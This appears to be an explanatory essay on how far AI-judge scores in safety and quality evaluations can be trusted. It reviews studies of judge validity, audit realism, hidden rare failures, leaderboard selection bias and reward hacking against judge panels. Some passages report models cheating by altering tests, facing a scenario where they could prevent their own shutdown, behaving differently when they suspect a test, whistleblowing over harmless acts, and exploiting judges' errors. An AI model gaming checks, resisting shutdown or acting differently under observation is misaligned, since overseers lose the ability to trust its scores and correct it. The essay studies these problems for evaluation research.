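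The image results show that highly reliable scores can have little validity. The judges rated how well generated images matched their instructions and how good they looked, with reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Choi and colleagues call this a validity gap, meaning that the judges evaluate something different from what people do. On text, the correlations with human ratings were between 0.2 and 0.5, and the researchers suggest that judges and people assess the same quality there but use the scale differently. Rescaling could correct that difference but not a validity gap.

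The evidence for the gap is limited because it comes from a single method of judging images, and noise in the human ratings could have lowered the correlations. Choi and colleagues also say that a judge should be compared with people only after it has passed their reliability and prompt-wording checks, and none of the seven judges passed the wording check on images.

### When every criterion gives the same answer

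Many rubrics ask for separate scores on several criteria, which lets evaluators check whether those scores measure different things (discriminant evidence). Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared models' responses with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

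For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so a ranking by style was almost the same as a ranking by correctness. Cronbach's alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, but it did not reveal this overlap. Feuer and colleagues calculated it separately for each criterion, with the questions as items, so it measures whether results on one question resemble results on the others. A high alpha is also easy to reach with so many questions. If all 500 count as items, an average correlation of just 0.02 between questions gives an alpha of 0.91.

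Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. Another possible explanation is that stronger models write responses that are more correct, more complete and better presented. Human ratings on the same criteria would help to decide between these explanations, but the study has none. When the judges scored each criterion separately, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models did not, so the pattern is probably not just a halo effect from scoring everything in one pass.

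They also checked whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from the rubric, by predicting each verdict from the judge's own scores on the five criteria. The table shows the share of variance in the verdicts that these scores did not explain.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
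| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

If an overall verdict is supposed to summarise the rubric, the criteria should explain most of the variance in the verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, they explained almost none of it. Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise in single verdicts, and some may come from the software, which recorded "no preference" whenever it could not extract an answer from the judge's output.

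Arena-Hard Auto produces its final rankings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and reporting the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. The criteria did explain 99.8 per cent of the variance in these ratings, but Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the disorder in the underlying verdicts.

Part of this improvement comes from averaging over hundreds of questions. But the paper's warning still applies to anyone who sees only the ranking, because the Bradley-Terry model will produce an orderly ranking even if the verdicts depend mainly on something outside the rubric. The study covers one benchmark and four judges that are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current judges.

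### Four judges and two clinicians

Newer judges can also agree with one another while applying a standard that experts do not share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. An appropriate reply would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged the 200 replies, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. Afrasyab, who is a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

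| Grader | Replies rated appropriate (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The judges unanimously approved 31 replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74 per cent of these and the more lenient clinician 84 per cent.

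The two clinicians agreed with a kappa of only 0.47, but neither was necessarily wrong. One doctor may want a chatbot to ask for the missing facts before giving any advice, while another may accept conditional advice with a warning. An evaluator has to choose between these policies before deciding whether the judges are too lenient.

The choice of clinician also affects how to combine the judges. When Afrasyab required all four judges, rather than at least two, to approve a reply before counting it as appropriate, kappa with the stricter clinician rose from 0.30 to 0.56. Kappa with the more lenient clinician rose only from 0.35 to 0.38.

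The shortened conversations raise another question about validity. The 50 labelled replies came from 33 prompts. According to Afrasyab's own check, the cut fell in the middle of a word in 24 of them, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. A model that can detect a broken word may not detect that a patient has left out a symptom, so the score partly measures a different and probably easier skill.

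These flawed prompts do not explain the judges' leniency. Across all 50 replies, the judges' average approval rate was 21 percentage points higher than the rate based on the majority vote of the three human raters. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that were actually missing information, the gap was 29 points.

Fifty replies and two independent clinicians are too few to establish how lenient AI judges are in general. Afrasyab was the study's only author and funded it through his own company, but the comparisons with the two clinicians do not depend on his labels.

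### Do models behave the same way outside the test?

The clinicians could check whether a judge had read a reply correctly, but not whether the model would have given a patient the same reply. When a model recognises that it is being tested, audits such as Petri's also leave it unclear whether the model would behave the same way in real use.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how easily a judge could tell Petri's audits from real use. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw an audit transcript next to a real one and had to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge got this wrong. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the judge did no better than guessing.

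The researchers used five coding scenarios with a test that no honest solution could pass, and the auditor told the target not to modify the tests. A target that cheats to make the code pass is "reward hacking". The average win rate was 4.6 per cent with the standard version of Petri. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of having it invent them.

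Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the target, and its rate of cheating did not differ significantly in the more realistic audits. This is weak evidence that the unrealistic audits had measured a real tendency, because each condition had only 50 audits and the judge still identified the more realistic ones about two thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. An older target, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, though the margins of error were wide.

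Realistic materials helped much less when the scenario was dramatic. In one such scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. A believable codebase can't make a situation look real when the judge hardly ever sees that situation in real use.

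An audit that looks like a test can still be informative. When the judge compared real conversations with one another, it tended to mistake those with harmful requests for tests. If target models make the same mistake, they may behave similarly in an obvious test and with some real users who make harmful requests. It is unclear how often target models make this mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in only about 1 per cent of their replies to real harmful requests, but they could have suspected a test without mentioning it.

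The win rate is itself a score from an AI judge, so its validity needs checking too. Kissane and colleagues compared it with how often the target said it was being tested and with a separate rating of each transcript's realism. Both measures also improved with the library, which is convergent evidence, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all three. The judge also had an advantage over any target because it could see a real transcript for comparison. The real coding transcripts were 25 sessions from one researcher's own work, which may not resemble other people's. The researchers did not manage to make chat-based audits more realistic.

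### The case against AI judges

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing that they were valid. Their position paper challenges four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can safely be scaled up, and that they are cheap.

Researchers usually defend AI judges with convergent evidence, showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues reply that the human ratings may not be valid either, and that studies often give people and judges different tasks. On SummEval, human raters scored the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of three later papers that tested judges against these ratings, one used its own definition of fluency, one gave no definition, and one added irrelevant material to the original. The judges scored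 summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A correlation between scores is hard to interpret when the quality being scored is defined differently for each. This is a strong objection to how researchers validate judges, but it would apply equally to a new panel of human raters validated the same way.

The doubts about capability are more specific to AI judges. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, and they warn that judges' explanations can be plausible without reflecting how the judges reached their scores. They also cite experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100 per cent of them as harmless. Such attacks are a serious problem for a filter that users are trying to get past, but less of one for a judge grading a model that has had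 no opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

That opportunity arises when developers use judges in training as well as in evaluation, which is the paper's main concern about scale. A model rewarded by a judge can learn to produce responses that the judge scores highly. Its score may then rise without any improvement in safety, and a judge from the same family may share the preferences the model has learned. Evidence that the judge agreed with people on earlier responses is no longer enough, because training has changed the responses. An evaluator needs new human labels, or at least a judge that was not used in the training.

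The paper's discussion of cost includes energy use, the possible spread of social biases and the effects on crowd workers who lose income. Messick thought the consequences of using a score were part of its validity, so on his view these effects are too. On Borsboom's account, they can be good reasons not to use a score, but they don't affect what it measures.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that validity depends on context, and the best reply to this case starts there. A score can be valid for one stated use even if it is invalid for others. In the medical study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered confidently despite missing information least often, and it still ranked first when Afrasyab left out any one judge or resampled the prompts. If the judges are about equally lenient towards every model, their scores support the claim that it did best of the four on these prompts. They do not support the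 claim that it fails only about 8 per cent of the time, because at least one clinician would have counted more failures.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a preprint on choosing judges, similarly recommends reporting evidence for the configuration and tasks that the evaluator intends to use. In its extended study, the results passed both overall checks, but strict alignment on precise instruction-following was only 0.377. Someone who wanted a judge for that purpose would have been misled by the overall result.

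Stating a score's intended use protects only people who use it that way. For example, a developer might show that a deception score works well for finding transcripts worth reading, and a customer might later interpret the same score as the rate at which the model lies to its users. The developer's evidence would not support that interpretation, which also requires that the test scenarios resemble real use and that the model behaves no better when it suspects it is being tested.

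## What can an average score hide from a decision-maker?

A score can be valid for its stated purpose and still lead to a bad decision. An average can hide rare severe behaviour among many transcripts, or a failure on one of several tests. A score is also likely to be too high if someone used it to choose or train the model.

### One disaster in a hundred transcripts

Suppose model A gets a harm score of 1, the lowest possible, on 99 per cent of transcripts and a 10 on the remaining 1 per cent, for a mean of 1.09. Model B is slightly rude in every conversation and always scores 1.9. The mean makes A look safer, but if a 10 means helping a user plan a murder, most people would rather deploy B.

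The mean is misleading here because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. An evaluator could replace each score with an estimate of the harm done. If a 10 is a thousand times as harmful as a 1.9, and a 1 is harmless, then A does ten times as much harm as B on average. But someone has to choose that factor, and with a factor of 50, B would be more harmful. A simpler option is to report other statistics alongside the mean.

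| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.9 | Hides rare severe cases |
| Median | 1 | 1.9 | Ignores rare cases completely |
| Maximum of 1,000 transcripts | 10 | 1.9 | Can depend on a single grading mistake |
| Share scoring 9 or 10 | 1% | 0% | Ignores cases just below the threshold |
| Mean of the worst 1 per cent | 10 | 1.9 | Uses very few transcripts |

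The maximum score tends to rise with the number of transcripts, so it is unfair to models that evaluators test more. An evaluator has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of A's severe responses in 100 transcripts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The maximum is also sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly gives a 10 to one harmless transcript in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 harmless transcripts has a 63 per cent chance of containing a false 10.

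Anthropic noticed that Petri's judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the rubric's explicit instructions, apparently because they had found something else worth flagging. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped, because it gave the judges a place to record what they had found.

The share of transcripts above a threshold is easier to compare between models, because it settles at a fixed value as the number of transcripts grows. The mean of the worst 1 per cent also reflects how bad those cases are, but with 300 transcripts it is an average of only three. Statisticians can fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate to events rarer than any in the sample. A scale that stops at 10 is poorly suited to this, because a bad case and a far worse one can both score 10.

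Evaluators should calculate these statistics before averaging over auditors. Suppose one of Petri's five auditors draws out the worst possible behaviour on a seed and its transcript scores 10, while the other four transcripts each score 1. The seed's average is 2.8, which looks like a mild problem.

In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic charted average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals and published example transcripts beside them. Transcripts can reveal details that summary statistics leave out. In the whistleblowing study, for example, models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. A whistleblowing rate alone would not separate these reports from reports of serious misconduct.

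### How much do 300 clean transcripts prove?

An evaluator may find no severe behaviour at all. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each transcript, independently, the chance of seeing nothing in n transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean transcripts, the 95 per cent upper limit is 1 per cent, so the model could still misbehave 10,000 times in a million conversations like those in the test. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean transcripts, and one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

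When no transcripts are flagged, the estimated upper limit on the rate of severe responses is too low if the transcripts resemble one another. Each model in the Petri pilot had 555 transcripts, which would give a limit of about 0.5 per cent if they were independent and none were flagged. But they came from only 111 seeds, and if a model always behaved the same way on a given seed, the limit would be 2.7 per cent. The limit is also too low if the judge misses severe responses. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, 300 transcripts without a flag give a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

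The main difficulty in estimating rare behaviour is the number of transcripts needed. If an evaluator runs 30,000 and the judge wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, someone has to read about 150 false alarms, which takes 75 hours at half an hour each. Comparing two models also takes many transcripts. An evaluator needs about 2,300 from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between severe-behaviour rates of 1 and 2 per cent.

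Evaluators can save effort by writing scenarios that provoke the behaviour, so that it appears more often. This helps them find out what a model can do and compare models. But, as with Petri's scores, the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

### Opposite results that cancel out

Averaging over different tests can hide large changes in both directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a single-author preprint, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check that models refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

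The models answered the questions directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works on a task. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed the overall safety rate by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the answers. It lowered the rate by 7.3 points, from 75.9 to 68.6 per cent.

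The average loss of 7.3 points combines very different results from the four benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by about 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, raised them by about 7 on the refusal benchmark, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The average also depends on how many questions each benchmark has. If all four had equal weight, the loss would be about 5.2 points.

Even the small change on sycophancy is an average of very different results. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid results on this benchmark.

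| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A company planning to run Claude Opus 4.6 inside this scaffold would expect almost no change if it saw only the average. Each model answered about 500 questions in each condition, so shifts of 17 and 19 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

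The scaffold may have lowered the scores without making the models less safe in general. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. On a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Gringras put the options back and recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

Question format mattered even without a scaffold that split the questions up. In a separate experiment with 4,400 responses, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

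| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences may come partly from the grading, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. For a decision-maker, the cause of the differences may matter less than their effect on rankings. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in multiple-choice form, with 57 per cent against 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus was the best, with 75 per cent against 60 for GPT-5.2. There were only 70 sycophancy questions, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

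An average can also hide a scoring bug. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, the scoring program searched each response for a capital letter as the model's answer and sometimes mistook the "I" in phrases such as "I can determine that" for the answer. This contributed to a 48-point gap between two software packages, and the gap fell to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the bug by reading the responses.

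### A reliability between 0 and 0.88

Gringras also used a G study, which treated the benchmarks and scaffolds as samples from a larger set, to estimate how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks ranks models. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879.

The data can't settle whether the composite is reliable, because this interval also includes values that most researchers would call good. The 60,112 evaluations make each model's score on these benchmarks fairly precise, but the analysis had only five models and four benchmarks for estimating how consistently some models do better than others.

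The limits of the interval are rough because they come from repeatedly drawing five models at random from the same five, with repeats allowed, and about 96 per cent of draws include at least one model more than once. The central estimate also changed a great deal with the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a different fitting method, and 0 before faulty records were excluded. The interval included 0 in every case.

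The result is therefore a reason to get more evidence before using this composite to approve or reject a model. It doesn't show that scores on the individual benchmarks are unreliable, or that a composite of other tests would be. With 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the projected reliability is 0.51, though this figure rests on the same uncertain estimates. The opposite shifts in sycophancy are stronger evidence against relying on an average, because a particular customer could miss them.

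Gringras proposes replacing the composite with a scorecard that gives a separate safety rate for each benchmark and each way of deploying the model. It also reports the number needed to harm, a statistic from medicine, which here means the average number of queries per extra unsafe response. For map-reduce, this is 1/0.073, or about 14. That figure is easy to understand, but it also averages over benchmarks with different results. The number is 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, while map-reduce improved the score on the refusal benchmark.

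The preprint rates the cost of testing both question formats as low and the cost of adding a scaffold test as medium. A scorecard also gives its reader more work, because four benchmarks and four configurations produce 16 rates per model, and the reader has to decide which matter most.

A decision-maker can instead set a minimum score for every test, so that good results cannot make up for a bad one. A model that scores 99 on three tests and 59 on a fourth has an average of 89, the same as a model that scores 89 on all four, but only the second would pass a minimum of 80. Setting minimums also raises the risk of rejecting an acceptable model by chance. An acceptable model with a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 12 independent tests has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one.

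### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which responds safely 90 per cent of the time, and tests each version on 400 prompts. The standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points. By chance, some versions will score above 90 per cent and others below, and the developer will probably choose one that scored above. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the expected score of the top version is about 92.3 per cent.

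| Equal versions tested | Average overrating of the winner, in standard errors | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |

The winner's confidence interval does not correct for this overrating. A 95 per cent interval normally lies entirely above the correct value about 2.5 per cent of the time, but the interval for the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions does so 22 per cent of the time. The overrating is usually smaller if some versions really are better than others, because the winner is more likely to have won on merit.

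The developer can still sensibly choose the version with the highest score, but should not report the score that decided the choice. Testing the winner on 400 new prompts gives an estimate without this selection bias, and adds only a tenth to the 4,000 responses already collected. New prompts don't remove a lead that comes from a judge's preferences, so the developer also needs a different judge or human raters.

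### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Selection of this kind affected Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few providers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

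If those 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score among them would have been too high by about two standard errors. They probably differed in quality, so part of the top version's lead may have been real. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the platform seemed to show one of their models to users less often than its rivals.

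Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast new votes, and disputed several of the study's other claims. It promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple versions. It also said that if more than ten versions had been in private testing at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

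New votes reduce the bias, but more slowly if the old votes are kept. If a model's score combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new votes, about half of the overrating remains. Discarding the private votes would remove all of it. The label doesn't apply to a provider that tests exactly ten versions, although the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions is overrated by about 1.5 standard errors.

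Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each provider to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Readers could then allow for the selection, but developers would have to reveal results for versions they never meant to release, which might discourage useful testing. If the versions were equally good, a limit of three would reduce the overrating to 0.85 standard errors.

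The researchers also warned that the version on the leaderboard might not be the one customers could use. Under its September 2025 leaderboard policy, LMArena lists only generally available models, which addresses part of this concern.

New votes cannot undo the effects of training a model on Arena's own data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard uses the same kind of queries as Arena, so the model may have become better at answering them, but the gain may not carry over to other uses. Access to the data was also uneven. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30 per cent.

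### When a panel's score becomes the target

The same problem arises when developers use a panel to improve individual responses. In best-of-K selection, a model writes K responses to a prompt, and the panel's favourite becomes the answer. The winning response tends to be one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the average overrating is at most

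√(2 × v × ln K)

plus any constant shift in the panel's scores for that prompt. Here v describes the spread of the error in the panel's mean. For normally distributed errors, it is the variance of that error.

In the earlier example, each judge's error has a variance of 0.6, half of it shared among judges, and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.63. If the K responses are equally good and the errors are normal, the winner is overrated on average by the following amounts.

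| Panel | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 1.19 | 2.51 |
| 9 judges, half of the error shared | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| Unlimited judges, half of the error shared | 0.84 | 1.78 |
| 9 judges, no shared error | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Averaging nine judges with independent errors cuts the overrating to a third of a single judge's. If half of the error is shared, averaging nine judges cuts it only to three quarters, and adding more hardly helps. When such a panel chooses from 1,000 responses, its overrating is about three times the standard deviation of true quality.

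The formula gives an upper limit, and the harm may be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings, the overrating never exceeded 56 per cent of its limit. Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much quality a decision-maker loses by choosing the panel's favourite instead of the best response, and the simulated loss never exceeded 12 per cent of that limit.

They also tested a panel of five judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and the panel chose one answer per problem. Only about 3 per cent of the answers were correct, so the panel did much better than chance by choosing a correct answer on 10 per cent of the problems. But about 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and on most of these the panel chose a wrong one.

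Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the winning answer was overrated. No other method of combining scores, including CARE, was clearly better than the simple mean for choosing answers. The results come from one task and a very weak answering model, so they may not apply to current systems.

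Training a model on the panel's scores could further exploit errors the graders share. Afrin and Shihab tested this only in a pilot with three training runs, too few to show whether their method of choosing training data helped. They also review two larger studies, by Thomas Coste and colleagues (2024) and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). Both found that panels of reward models, which developers train to score responses, often reduce the problem. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, however, models could still exploit errors that every panel member shared, and panels worked better when their members already differed before learning to score responses.

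Disagreement within the panel does not reveal these shared errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing else in the scores can. If the true quality of some responses were higher and every judge's error on them lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same.

An outside measure of quality, such as human labels, also has errors, and its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. The preprint therefore proposes using two outside measures with unrelated errors to calculate an upper limit on the panel's overrating. The method may need too much data to be practical. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and the researchers estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

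A cheaper defence is to check the result with judges that were not used in training or, better, with new human labels after each round. But repeated checking brings back the selection problem. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one that scores best on those labels needs another set of labels to estimate how good that model is.
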